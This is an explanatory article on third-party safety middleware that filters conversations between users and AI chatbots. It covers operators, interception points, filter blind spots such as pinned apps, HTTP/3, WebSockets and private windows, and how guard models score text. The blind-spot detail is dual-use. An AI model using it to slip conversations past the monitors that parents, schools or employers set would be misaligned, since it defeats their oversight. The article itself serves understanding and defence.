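# Independent safety middleware between users and AI models

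## What is independent safety middleware, and who runs it?

Independent safety middleware, or middleware for short, is software that sits between a person and an AI model and screens what passes between them. Someone other than the AI company runs it, usually without that company's help. For example, Canopy sells parental-control software that runs on a teenager's device. When a teenager asks a chatbot in a browser what it would wear if the two of them were on a date, the software detects that the conversation is drifting toward explicit text. It then replaces the chatbot's reply with a harmless one, without notifying the teenager: "Let's keep it friendly. Want help with something else?" *Meet Canopy's Chatbot Content Filter* (Litwin, 2026) announced the feature on 18 March, and it covers ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Perplexity and Claude.

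### Where the definition stops

A tool counts as middleware if its operator does not control the AI model and the tool acts for the user or for someone responsible for the user. Canopy meets both conditions because OpenAI, Google and the other chatbot companies control the models, and a parent picks the filter and pays for it.

A chatbot company's own protections fail the first test. The company is a provider, and its protections (model training, input and output filters, age checks, parental controls and crisis messages) make up the provider safety layer. Some of them closely resemble Canopy. According to Consumer Reports, OpenAI lets parents link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's, limit sensitive content, switch off image generation and receive an alert if the teenager shows warning signs of self-harm. Meta added supervision tools to its own AI app in October, according to MediaPost's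 *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026). But OpenAI decides what counts as sensitive or as a warning sign, and its controls apply only to ChatGPT. Canopy ties its filter to the device, so the filter still applies when someone opens a different chatbot or a new account.

A filter that a developer builds into its own product is harder to classify, partly because some developers also call it middleware. Reddy and Reddy (2025), in *Preventing Another Tessa*, call their design "safety middleware". Tessa was a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States suspended in 2023 after it gave weight-loss advice to vulnerable users. Reddy and Reddy propose to screen requests to such an assistant with a word list and a language model that applies a written policy. A developer who rents a model from OpenAI does not control that model,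 so this kind of filter can pass the first test. It fails the second because the developer installs it for the sake of its own product, and the user cannot choose it or take it to another chatbot. *ChannelGuard* (2026), a paper on defences for systems that combine several models, calls safety "borrowed" when it comes from the provider and may vanish with a change of model, and "owned" when the developer can inspect, test and keep it. Independent middleware would give users, or their parents, some owned safety.

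An internet company that blocks a chatbot on government orders also fails the second test, even if it uses the same equipment as a family filter. ThePrint reported one such case in the Philippines, where the authorities told telecoms firms to block Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, after Indonesia and Malaysia had restricted it for generating sexual content.

### Some basic terms

Most people send prompts, the text they write to a chatbot, through a website or an app. Other software uses an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Either way, TLS encrypts the text between the user's device and the provider's server. A router or an internet company along the route can normally see which service the user contacts but cannot read the text. Middleware that judges individual answers therefore has to read them on the user's device or decrypt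 them along the way, which some proxies (go-betweens that receive and forward traffic) can do.

Once a filter has the text, it needs a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as "explicit" and "acceptable". Classifiers make two kinds of mistake. Suppose a filter checks 980 harmless messages and 20 harmful ones. If it flags 49 of the harmless messages, its false-alarm rate is 5%. If it lets 4 of the harmful ones through, its miss rate is 20%. Making a filter stricter usually lowers its miss rate and raises its false-alarm rate. False alarms can affect ordinary websites. In June 2026, some Sky Broadband customers in Britain could not open the National Health Service website, apparently because Sky had blocked it by accident, ISPreview reported. Families who buy a filter have little information about how often it makes these mistakes. *To Block Or Not To Block* (Liberato,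 Affinito and colleagues, 2025), a study of parental controls in routers, software and DNS services (which look up internet addresses), starts from the observation that the way such controls block content remains hidden.

### From news feeds to chatbots

Programmers have long used "middleware" for any software that connects other software. The political sense of the word dates from 2020, when a Stanford working group under the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed middleware as a remedy for the power of Google, Facebook and Twitter over public debate. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) records Fukuyama's complaint that large private companies have neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to decide which information to amplify or suppress. The group wanted a market of outside companies, rather than the state, to filter and rank what people see on the platforms, with each user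 picking the company whose judgment they preferred. Fukuyama's example was NewsGuard, a browser plug-in that rated the credibility of more than 6,000 news and information sources.

*Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest later account, based on a symposium on how to put the proposal into practice. It defines open, third-party middleware as outside software and services that stand between users and platforms and act as "delegated user agents". "Open" means that third parties can connect to the platform without undue restrictions. Users should also be able to combine services, such as a news filter from one company and a harassment filter from another. The definition excludes tools that a platform buys from a contractor for internal use, although people have called those middleware too. Hogg and colleagues write mainly about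 social media but expect much of the discussion to apply to search, shopping and perhaps soon to AI agents. *Rise of the Knowmebots* (Whitt, 2025) extends the discussion to AI and proposes that people use trusted personal agents, with middleware as a related tool, to deal with large companies' AI systems.

Filtering a chatbot is a different task from filtering a social media feed, though. A feed shows many people posts that already exist, so an outside service can rate sources in advance, as NewsGuard did, and move posts up or down. A chatbot writes its answer for one person at the moment of asking, so the filter has to judge new text shortly before it appears, and it has to read a private conversation to do so. The task is easier in one respect. Hogg and colleagues point out that moderation on social media also affects bystanders, whereas few people besides the user would ever have read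 a chatbot's answer.

Parents, schools and employers choose much of the AI middleware now on sale, and the person typing has no say in it. The Stanford group had instead imagined each consumer choosing a service for themselves.

### The operators and their motives

Apps for parents are the most familiar kind of middleware. Canopy, an American company, replaces explicit text and images. Bark, also American, mostly watches and reports. It began monitoring ChatGPT text chats on Android phones in February 2025 (Bark, 2025) and later added Gemini on computers through a browser extension (Bark, *Gemini Monitoring for Families and Schools is Here*, 2026). Parents use these apps to keep sexual material away from their children or to hear about signs of depression and self-harm, and the companies run them to attract subscribers.

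Schools buy similar tools on a larger scale. *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* (Klein, 2026) describes a product from Securly, a company that filters the web for school districts. In November 2025, Securly began letting districts set limits on AI use. A student who asks for a finished assignment may get general information on the topic instead. Securly analysed nearly 1.2 million interactions in more than 1,300 districts between December 2025 and February 2026. About one in five fell outside district policy, and 95% of the questions the system deflected were attempts to have schoolwork done. Roughly 2% of all interactions, more than 24,000, suggested possible violence, bullying or self-harm. These counts come from Securly itself, and they measure what its product flagged rather than how many students were in danger.

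The schools' motives include preventing cheating, keeping students safe and complying with the law. The chief of staff of Lightspeed Systems, a competitor of Securly, says in Teen Vogue's *School Surveillance Systems Threaten Student Privacy, New Knight Institute Lawsuit Alleges* that the federal Children's Internet Protection Act requires schools to monitor activity on their devices. Critics in the same article fear that such tools stifle students' speech.

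Employers filter traffic at the company's network. Microsoft sells them a gateway that sorts websites into categories, including artificial intelligence, and *Web Category Filtering* (text/plain, 2025) notes that Gemini's address falls into that category. A second Microsoft filter lists the same address as unclassified, although both products get most of their data from the same vendor. Employers typically worry about staff putting confidential documents in prompts and relying on unapproved tools. They fit the second test awkwardly because an employer is responsible for what its staff do at work but filters primarily to protect itself.

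Internet providers offer parental controls for different reasons. BT explains that it and other British companies promised the government to ask every customer whether they want them. Comcast has a more commercial motive. Its Xfinity Shield package combines parental controls with cybersecurity and motion detection, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Comcast rolls out new AI home-security system for internet users* (2026) presents it as an effort to diversify while the number of broadband customers levels off. In Malaysia, Tune Talk's *Global Tech Shift* (2026) advertises a mobile plan that lets parents restrict up to 56 categories of content in the network itself. Neither Comcast nor Tune Talk singles out chatbots. The router maker Keenetic does in *Block AI Companions on Home Wi-Fi* (2026), which is about chatbots that children turn to for personal advice. Tools that work from lists of sites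 can block a whole chatbot but cannot change individual answers.

Nonprofits have a clearer role as suppliers than as operators. The Internet Watch Foundation (2026), a British charity that works against child sexual abuse images, provides lists of web addresses to companies that filter networks, most recently to the platform KIDZONET. These lists don't suit chatbots well, because a chatbot's answers have no web addresses. Finally, some people install middleware to filter what they see themselves. Canopy markets its filter to adults who want to avoid explicit material without relying on the chatbot company to block it. Of all these customers, they come closest to the consumer Fukuyama had in mind.

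### What middleware can do

Middleware has five actions available, and many products combine several of them.

| Action | What the middleware does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Stops a prompt, an answer or a whole service | Keenetic routers shut AI companions out of the home network |
| Redact | Removes or replaces some or all of an answer | Canopy swaps an explicit reply for a mild one |
| Annotate | Leaves the answer visible and adds a warning, label or note | NewsGuard's ratings do this for news sources, as Stanford HAI describes |
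| Refer | Points the user to human help or other material | Klein reports that a student who asks Securly's system about a drug dose hears "ask a trusted adult" |
| Alert | Notifies a parent, teacher or other responsible person | Bark warns families about signs of self-harm in Gemini chats |

An alert is a referral sent to someone other than the user, and it can involve people the user doesn't know. At Lightspeed Systems, human specialists review conversations that the software has flagged and then phone or text the school district. Middleware can also refer the user directly to help, which some AI providers don't do. Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, questioned four AI companion services and found that most did not direct users who talked about suicide or self-harm to support services. A tool may also do none of the five. Lightspeed Systems' *How K-12 Districts Can Monitor Student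 AI Use Without Blocking It* announces a log of prompts and answers that officials can read but that doesn't change the conversation.

### Why independence, and from whom

The main argument for an outside operator is that a provider profits when people use its chatbot, so it has a reason to keep restrictions light and conversations long. Hogg and colleagues blame similar incentives for the faults of social media feeds, where sensational posts hold attention and so bring in revenue. Whitt quotes researchers inside the AI industry, at Google DeepMind, who warn that commercial aims may produce assistants that keep their users engaged or dependent.

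Protection also varies a good deal between providers. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) tested four chatbots with the same request. Gemini supplied harmful content, Claude refused every version, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it began, and ChatGPT fell in between. The Centre's *Online Harms AI Audit Technical Brief* (2026) found an even wider gap between the underlying models, with attacks succeeding 2% of the time against Anthropic's model and 62% against Google's. A parent who does not know which chatbot a child will open next has some reason to want a filter that covers them all, though it probably adds much less for a child who only uses the strictest one.

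Middleware makers have incentives too. *The AI Safety Toolkit for Parents* (2025), from the monitoring software company BrightCanary, tells parents that they cannot wait for platforms to catch up. When Grok caused alarm in Britain, the head of Rebel Internet, a small broadband company, called on the regulator to make larger rivals take more responsibility. Thames Gazette's *London-based ISP Rebel Internet calls for stronger child protection* reports the call and lists the parental controls that Rebel includes for its own customers. Unlike the AI provider, a middleware company funded by subscriptions gains nothing from longer chats. But it does gain when parents are worried, and frequent alerts may persuade them that the product is working.

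Whitt answers that the intermediary should owe the user legal duties of care and loyalty, because without them it may become a "double agent" that claims to represent one party while it serves another. Fukuyama doubted that enough consumers would pay for the middleware in the Stanford proposal, and suggested to Stanford HAI that the government might require platforms to share advertising revenue with the companies that make it. Those companies would then have a stake in the business they were supposed to correct. In schools, Securly already both provides a chatbot and filters those of other companies. Its own chatbot accounted for 28% of the student interactions that Klein reports, compared with 42% for ChatGPT and 21% for Gemini, both of which it filters.

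## Where can an outsider read or change a conversation with an AI?

Suppose someone opens ChatGPT in a browser and types a question about the nearest grocery store, including their home address. The question first appears as ordinary text on the screen, where other software on the device may be able to read it. When the person presses Enter, the browser encrypts the message and sends it to OpenAI's servers through the internet provider's network, and perhaps also an employer's or school's network. The model's answer comes back the same way in small pieces, which the browser decrypts and puts on the page.

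An outsider can intercept a message at several points along this route. Whether the message is readable or encrypted at a given point largely determines what a filter can do there.

### The internet provider and the DNS resolver

Before the browser can send the question about the grocery store, it has to find ChatGPT's server. It sends the server's host name (the name in the address bar), but not the question, to a DNS resolver, which returns a numerical IP address. Many households use their internet provider's resolver, but a family can choose a filtering resolver, which checks each name against a list of unwanted sites. If ChatGPT is on the list, the resolver withholds the address and the page doesn't load.

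The internet provider carries the encrypted question and can see the server's IP address. It usually sees the host name too, because the browser sends that name before encryption begins so that a server, which may host many websites, can identify the right one. *RFC 9849*, an Internet Engineering Task Force standard published in March 2026, describes this name as perhaps the most sensitive information that TLS leaves unencrypted.

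An internet provider can use the host name to block ChatGPT, but it cannot filter individual answers. Requests for a recipe and for explicit fiction go to the same host name, and encryption makes both look like random data in transit. TLS also checks for tampering, so the browser would reject an answer if the provider changed any part of it.

A network can occasionally block a single feature. OpenAI's *Network recommendations for ChatGPT errors on web and apps* lists 29 host names, or groups of them, for companies to allow. Uploaded files go to a different host name from the chat, so blocking that name stops uploads but not text conversations. Some of the listed names belong to other companies, such as the payment service Stripe, so blocking the whole list would probably break parts of unrelated websites.

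The IETF's new standard for Encrypted Client Hello, an extension of TLS, makes even this kind of blocking harder because it hides the host name too. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) points out that encrypting the name helps little if the site has its own IP address. If the site shares an address with many others, as customers of large hosting networks often do, an observer can identify only the hosting network. The internet provider then has to let the chatbot through or block every site at that address.

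Blocking an IP address can also disrupt other sites that share it. In Spain, internet providers block IP addresses to stop unlicensed streams of football matches. *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*, from the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), which collects network tests from volunteers, measured the side effects. On one mobile network, Digi Mobil, the interference affected 7,334 IP addresses, which hosted 10,759 domain names. More of these addresses belonged to Amazon's cloud service than to any other company. The blocks weren't aimed at chatbots, but blocking a chatbot on a shared address would cause the same problem.

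The Philippine block on Grok followed one in Malaysia. Malaysia's communications regulator wrote to X Corp and xAI on 3 and 8 January 2026 about harmful content from Grok. When the companies did not fix the problem, the regulator directed internet providers to restrict Grok on websites and mobile platforms from 11 January, according to Newswav's *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups*. Malaysia and Indonesia were the first countries to block Grok, Ng and Tarigan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*.

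Malaysia lifted its restriction later that month, after X confirmed that it had put the required safety measures in place, the national news agency Bernama reported. Indonesia followed around the beginning of February, based on a written commitment from X that officials said they would keep checking (ministry statement in APSN, 2026). The blocks cut off everyone in both countries from harmless answers as well as harmful ones, and only X could change the answers themselves. Grok also runs inside X, where a filter that blocks by host name can't single out Grok's answers if they come from the same host names as everything else.

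Network blocking also tends to leave users without an explanation. OONI's *Measuring Internet Censorship* notes that users whose encrypted connections are blocked typically see a generic error instead of a page explaining the block. An internet provider could text a parent that someone had tried to open a chatbot, but it has no good way to show the child a helpline number in place of the answer.

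### The inspection proxy

An inspection proxy can read the text because whoever controls the device has set it to trust the proxy. TLS relies on certificates, which are digital documents used to confirm a website's identity. Each device keeps a list of root certificates from the organisations it trusts to sign other certificates. If a stranger on the network poses as ChatGPT, the browser blocks the connection because no trusted organisation signed the stranger's certificate. An employer or school can add another root certificate to the devices it manages, and the browser will then accept certificates signed by the holder of that root certificate.

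Cloudflare, an American company that delivers and protects traffic for many websites, sells a proxy of this kind called Gateway. Cloudflare's *TLS decryption*, a help page last updated in June 2026, sets out how it works. If an employee sends the question about the grocery store from a company laptop, the process runs roughly like this:

1. The company has installed a root certificate on the laptop beforehand, either Cloudflare's or its own.
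2. When the browser asks for ChatGPT, Gateway responds in ChatGPT's place with a certificate that the laptop now accepts. It opens a second encrypted connection to the real ChatGPT.
3. The browser encrypts the question and sends it to Gateway, which decrypts it in one of Cloudflare's data centres.
4. Gateway compares the text with the company's rules and stops it if a rule forbids it.
5. If the question passes, Gateway encrypts it again and forwards it to OpenAI. The answer goes through the same treatment on its way back.

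The page looks the same as usual to the employee. Cloudflare says it decrypts and inspects requests only in memory and doesn't write them to disk at this stage.

After decrypting the traffic, the proxy still has to find the question and answer in it. ChatGPT's website exchanges data with OpenAI's servers through a private, undocumented API, and other chatbots have private APIs of their own. Cloudflare's *Beyond the ban* (2025) explains how the company's AI prompt protection feature reads prompts and answers in ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity. Cloudflare studies the structure of each chatbot's API and matches its messages to user actions, a process it calls operation mapping. When the grocery question arrives, Gateway first identifies the application as ChatGPT and the operation as "SendPrompt", then uses these to choose a decoder and locate the prompt in the message.

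The answer is harder to inspect because ChatGPT sends it while the model is still writing. In Cloudflare's example, a one-line joke arrives in five fragments, mixed with messages that carry no text for the user. A filter that searched each fragment separately could miss a phrase split between two of them, so Gateway joins the fragments into the full answer. It also extracts the conversation's ID so that security staff can later group the prompts and answers from that conversation.

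Once the proxy has the text, it can treat messages differently. A company could block prompts that contain personal information, such as a question about groceries that Cloudflare gives as an example, and let others through. It could also set rules for particular staff. One policy in Cloudflare's announcement stops employees in engineering, marketing, product and finance from asking ChatGPT for other people's personal details, which human resources may need for its work.

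Companies can also restrict what people do with a chatbot, regardless of what they write in it. Cloudflare (2025) describes controls on prompts, voice, uploads and sharing, which vary by application. A firm might allow questions to ChatGPT but forbid file uploads. These controls only work for products whose APIs Cloudflare has mapped, and Cloudflare's *Application Granular Controls* lists the same four chatbots as prompt protection does. Companies have to use cruder rules for other chatbots.

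Gateway handles blocking, alerts and referrals best of the five actions that middleware can take. It can log a forbidden exchange for security staff. Cloudflare's *HTTP policies* also describes how to redirect a request to another page, such as an explanation of company policy, and how to show the employee a notification of up to 100 characters. None of the actions listed there rewrites part of an answer. A proxy could in principle do that, since it holds the decrypted text and re-encrypts it, but its maker would have to produce a message that the chatbot's page could still display.

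### The browser extension

A browser extension works at the user's end of the encrypted connection. The browser has to decrypt the answer to show it, so the extension needs no root certificate. It does need permission to read and change pages on the chatbot's site, which the user or an administrator usually grants at installation.

A browser keeps a web page in memory as a tree of elements. In a chatbot's page, one branch may hold the conversation, with a smaller branch for each prompt and answer, and another may hold the text box and send button. A browser extension can search this tree with a small program called a content script. The script can have the browser notify it whenever the page adds something to the conversation, then copy the new text to a classifier and act on the result. It can redact an answer by replacing its text, or annotate it by inserting a new element beside it, such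 as a warning or a link to a source. It can also watch the text box and hold back a prompt before the page sends it.

This makes the extension one of the most flexible interception points, because it can take all five actions. It is also sensitive, because a malicious extension could use the same permission to copy whole conversations. Any changes an extension makes exist only in that browser. OpenAI's server still holds the original answer, so the user will see it if they open the same conversation on a phone.

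A browser extension that filters web pages may not filter chatbot conversations. *AI Parental Control*, an extension on the Chrome Web Store, is advertised as using OpenAI's technology to analyse each page as it loads and block it if it is unsuitable. That may suit ordinary websites, where the text is usually there from the start, but a chatbot's page is nearly empty when it loads and fills up as the user chats. An extension that checked the page only once would miss almost all of the conversation. If it did check every answer, a teenager could use up the free version's 25 daily analyses in one conversation. The extension has 16 users and has not been updated since November 2024.

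### Software on the device

Software installed on a phone or computer can reach beyond the browser, as far as the operating system allows. The simplest tools use the operating system's controls for parents and administrators. These can prevent an app from opening, limit how long someone uses it, or require a parent's approval for new apps. They work well for keeping a child away from a chatbot, but they don't show what the child asked it.

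Other tools read the screen. Some take screenshots and use image recognition to find text or nudity. On Android, an app can also use accessibility functions, which exist so that screen readers can read other apps aloud to blind people. With the user's permission, a monitoring app can receive the same text and pass it to a classifier. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the chatbot's app has already decrypted the answer for display. Apple separates apps more strictly on the iPhone, where a parental-control app can block another app but generally can't read its contents. This may be why Bark's monitoring of ChatGPT began on Android phones.

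Software that reads the screen receives an answer when the user does, or slightly later, which limits its ability to prevent harm. It can alert a parent or cover the answer with its own window, but it normally can't rewrite text inside another app.

*Product showcase* (Pogorelec, 2026), a September review for Help Net Security, describes Helmit, a parental-control app that combines several of these methods. On Android, it asks for permission to restrict apps and can obtain administrator rights so that a child can't simply uninstall it. It filters websites by sending the phone's traffic through a VPN, a private tunnel to a server. It also connects to services such as WhatsApp, Instagram and Gmail and analyses activity there every few minutes. Its alerts show parents only the messages that triggered them. Checking every few minutes is too slow to hold back a chatbot's answer, but it may be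 quick enough to alert a parent to grooming. Helmit does not yet connect to any AI chatbot, although the company plans to add more platforms. Parents who buy it to monitor a child's conversations could easily assume that it covers ChatGPT.

Canopy's filter runs on iPhones, Android devices, Windows PCs, Macs and Chromebooks, but Canopy didn't explain in its announcement how the filter works. One common method is to run a small inspection proxy on the device, using a root certificate that the parent installs during setup. This kind of filter can replace an answer before the browser displays it, but it has the same difficulties as Cloudflare's proxy because it has to parse each chatbot's messages.

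### The relay

All the operators described so far try to read or change a conversation between the user and the provider's website or app. With a relay, the user or the user's organisation sends its messages to the outsider, which forwards them to the provider through its API and passes the answer back. The relay is the intended recipient of the messages, so it can decrypt them without a special certificate on the device. The provider's API is documented, so the relay's developer does not have to work out where the prompt is.

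Cloudflare also sells a relay, AI Gateway, which companies can put between their own AI applications and the models they rent. Cloudflare's *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)* describes a filter in the relay that checks prompts and answers for sensitive data. The filter applies the same rules to every provider the relay supports. If it blocks an answer, the application receives an error message instead. If it only flags an answer, the relay passes on the original with a note in the attached technical information. The user sees a warning only if the developer programmed the application to show one.

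This relay collects the complete answer from the provider, scans it and then releases it all at once, so the user no longer sees it appear word by word. Companies that can't accept the delay may check prompts only. The relay also stores some answers to reuse when the same request comes in again, and it doesn't rescan them. If a company tightens its rules, an answer that passed under the old rules can keep reaching users until the stored copy expires.

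A relay can read everything people send through it, and users have to trust that it passes the answers on unaltered. But it has no access to messages sent any other way, so someone who opens ChatGPT's own website or app bypasses it without noticing. A relay for families would therefore need its own chat page that children were willing to use, and parents would still have to block the original chatbots. This is much less of a problem for a company that builds its own AI tools, because its developers decide where the messages go.

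### The interception points compared

| Interception point | What the operator can read | What it can do | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet provider or DNS resolver | The host name or IP address of the service | Block the service; alert the account holder when someone tries to open it | The text of any prompt or answer |
| Inspection proxy | Decrypted traffic that it knows how to decode | Block single messages, refer the user to another page, alert staff; redact or annotate if the maker adds this | Devices without its certificate, and apps that reject it |
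| Browser extension | The contents of pages for which it has permission | All five actions | Other apps, other browsers and other devices |
| Software on the device | What the operating system exposes, from the names of apps to the text on the screen | Block apps, alert a parent, cover the screen; redact if it also filters web traffic | Other devices and, on iPhones, most text inside other apps |
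| Relay | Every prompt and answer that passes through it | All five actions, if the application can display the result | Conversations on the provider's own website or app |

### Conversations that the filter misses

Native apps, which people install instead of opening a website, cause one of the largest gaps in outside access. Browser extensions don't work in them, and many block inspection proxies through certificate pinning, which means accepting only certificates on a list fixed by the app's maker. Cloudflare says that most mobile apps do this. OpenAI warns that inspection can cause errors in ChatGPT's Mac app and advises companies to turn it off, if possible, for all of OpenAI's public host names. Following this advice would also exempt ChatGPT in the browser, where inspection had been working. Once an administrator exempts a site, Cloudflare's Gateway can no longer log or block individual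 requests to it or scan them for sensitive data. OpenAI tells companies that have to inspect traffic to contact its support team, and suggests using the web version in the meantime.

Canopy takes a blunter approach and blocks the ChatGPT and Grok apps, so the user has to use the browser, where the filter works. This closes the gap, but the user loses the apps, and it depends on the parent or the software identifying every app that contains a chatbot. Microsoft's two filters treat Gemini differently, which suggests that such lists are never quite complete.

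Filters built for text also work poorly on voice and images. ChatGPT Voice uses a separate type of connection where possible, so a tool that reads the text chat doesn't automatically receive the sound. Cloudflare's system lets a company block voice in some applications, which is much easier than judging what is said. The filter in Cloudflare's relay doesn't decode images or file attachments embedded in a message in the usual encoded form, or follow links to files stored elsewhere. It would therefore treat the prompt "summarise this" as harmless whatever the attachment contained. Canopy says it filters images that chatbots generate, but only in the browser.

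Some gaps in inspection depend on the protocol that carries the traffic. Many websites now use HTTP/3, a newer version of the web's basic protocol, which runs over a transport method called QUIC. Gateway's proxy doesn't handle QUIC by default, so HTTP/3 traffic passes the filter uninspected until an administrator turns on another setting, according to Cloudflare's *HTTP/3 inspection*. Once that setting is on, Chrome falls back to the older protocol, while Firefox and Edge keep using HTTP/3 and Gateway inspects it. An administrator who tested the filter in a browser that happened to use the older protocol could overestimate how much traffic it inspects.

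WebSockets, which are connections that stay open so that either side can send messages at any time, raise a similar difficulty. OpenAI uses them for conversation updates in ChatGPT and for the model's output in its programming tool, Codex. A 2024 version of Cloudflare's *Filter WebSocket traffic* stated that Gateway recorded the opening of such a connection but neither inspected nor logged what went through it. Cloudflare may have changed this since. Forcepoint, another security company, offers an option to let WebSocket traffic through uninspected while still inspecting the rest of the application's traffic. Its *Auto tunneling of WebSocket Traffic* presents this as a way to avoid larger exemptions. OpenAI warns that some features may stall if a company's network blocks or rewrites these connections. Administrators thus have a strong incentive to let them through, since staff are more likely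 to complain about a broken tool than about uninspected messages.

Other gaps come more from people's habits. Browsers generally disable extensions in private windows unless someone allows them, so a parent who relies on an extension has to check that setting too. A filter on a child's laptop doesn't cover a friend's phone, and employers have the same problem with staff who use their own devices. Some employers leave this gap open on purpose. Cloudflare suggests that companies with software on employees' personal devices can inspect only traffic for the company's own addresses, so that the employer doesn't see private conversations with a chatbot.

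Failures caused by redesigns are harder to notice. An extension has to find the answer in the page, often by looking for a label that the chatbot's programmers gave to that part of the page. If they change the label, the extension finds nothing to filter. A proxy that decodes a private API can fail in the same way when the message format changes. Cloudflare's announcement does not specify whether its filter would let through a message it can't decode (fail open) or stop it (fail closed). A parent who receives no alerts for a month can't tell whether there was nothing to report or the filter had stopped working. The tool's maker could have it check regularly that it still recognises prompts and answers, and warn the parent when it doesn't.

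There is little public evidence on how often any of this happens. OONI's figures from Spain measure how many unrelated sites a network block can hit, not how blocks affect chatbots. Cloudflare and Canopy name the chatbots their filters cover, but their announcements don't include what share of conversations the filters inspect or how long repairs take after a redesign. An outside tester with modest resources could learn a lot by sending the same prompts through the website, the phone app and voice mode every week and recording which ones reached the filter. Until someone publishes such results, a list of supported chatbots is best read as a list of those that worked when the maker last checked.

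A company can avoid several of these gaps by scanning its AI accounts instead of the traffic to them. Cloudflare (2025) offers a scanner that connects to a company's ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini accounts through the providers' own interfaces. It needs no software on the device, so it can check files whether employees upload them from a laptop or a phone. But it examines material already in the account, so it can raise an alert but can't stop a message before it reaches the provider. What it can scan also depends on the interfaces each provider offers. At its launch in August 2025, the scanner could find sensitive data in files attached to ChatGPT and Claude chats, but it couldn't yet scan prompts. For Gemini, it was mostly limited to checking login security and unused licences, because Google didn't provide the necessary interfaces.

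## How does a filter reach a verdict before the answer appears?

Once a filter can read a conversation, it has to decide whether to step in, preferably before the user sees the answer. Suppose a teenager asks a chatbot how to live on 800 calories a day. A typical filter handles the exchange in five steps:

1. It collects the text of the question or answer, along with any context it has, such as earlier messages or the user's age.
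2. It scores the text, for instance with a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the text is to be harmful.
3. It compares the score with a threshold, which the filter's maker or a parent has set.
4. It acts on the result, either by letting the text through or by taking one of the five actions described earlier, such as blocking it or alerting a parent.
5. It logs the verdict so that someone can look for mistakes later.

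Context can change the verdict. A question about the calories in an apple is harmless from most people, but it may be a warning sign after ten messages about fasting. A filter that scores each message separately will miss that sign. Reddy and Reddy list this failure among the weaknesses of Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot.

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that an answer is harmful, a the loss from a false alarm and m the loss from a miss. The expected loss is (1 − p)a if the filter blocks the answer and pm if it lets the answer through, so blocking is better when p is greater than a/(a + m). A parent who thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm should block anything that scores above 0.2. An employer who thinks a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss should block only what scores above 0.8.

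This calculation assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the texts that score 0.2 are harmful. Many filters don't meet this standard. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) reports an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 13 percentage points for a classifier based on word statistics and about 1 point for a small language model trained for the task.

A filter can also have two thresholds. Reddy and Reddy suggest blocking requests that score above the higher one, allowing those that score below the lower one, and asking for a review or clarification in between. A human reviewer would usually be too slow for a live chat, but the filter could ask the teenager what they meant.

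### Word rules, guard models and written policies

The simplest way to score a text is to search it for forbidden words and patterns. Reddy and Reddy's rules catch phrases such as "lose weight" and any number of two to four digits followed by "calories". Word rules need very little computing power, work on any phone and make it easy to see why the filter blocked something. They miss "c@l0r!es" unless someone has added that spelling, and they miss a question about how to slim down. They also block harmless messages, such as "I'm scared I'll lose weight again" from someone recovering from an eating disorder.

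A guard model learns from examples instead of a list of forbidden words. Its developers collect thousands of texts, label each one safe or unsafe, and train the model to predict the label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier of this kind is never given the policy behind the labels and has to infer it from the examples. It can recognise a request for diet tips that contains none of the listed words, but its developers have to retrain it when the policy changes.

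The most flexible method is to give a general language model the text and a written policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, work this way and output their reasoning. The maker of a family filter could change what it blocks by editing a sentence of the policy. In March 2026, OpenAI released ready-made policies for teenagers, including one on harmful body ideals. OpenAI intends them as a starting point and doesn't guarantee that they keep teenagers safe, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026).

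A policy for a general chatbot is hard to write because people ask the chatbot about everything. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's filter for its own customer-service software. Uber's task is easier because it can list what the software is for and reject everything else. A family filter for ChatGPT mostly has to describe what it forbids, so it will have gaps wherever its writers failed to anticipate something.

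OpenAI's policy-reading models are flexible, but the company acknowledges that they can be slow and expensive to run, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform them. In some of its product launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested leading models on written policies and found that prices vary a lot between models of similar quality.

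Four other papers give a rough idea of the delays. *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025) timed a filter that compares prompts with stored rules and examples. *RealGuard* (2026) timed several guard models, while *PolicyGuard* (2026) and *AdaGuard* (2026) timed models that read a policy. The papers used different hardware and texts, so only large differences between their timings mean much.

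| Method | Time per check | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stored rules and examples | 11–15 ms | *A Self-Improving Architecture* |
| Guard model with 8 billion parameters, short verdict | 29 ms | *RealGuard* |
| Guard model with 8 billion parameters, reasoning before the verdict | 792 ms | *RealGuard* |
| Written policy, direct verdict | 95 ms | Pal and colleagues |
| Written policy for programming assistants | 669 ms | *PolicyGuard* |
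| Written policy, reasoning before the verdict | 7.45 s | *AdaGuard* |

Uber's model reads a policy in under a tenth of a second. Most of the delay seems to come from writing out the reasoning. The two guard models from *RealGuard* are the same size, but the one that reasons before giving a verdict takes about 27 times as long.

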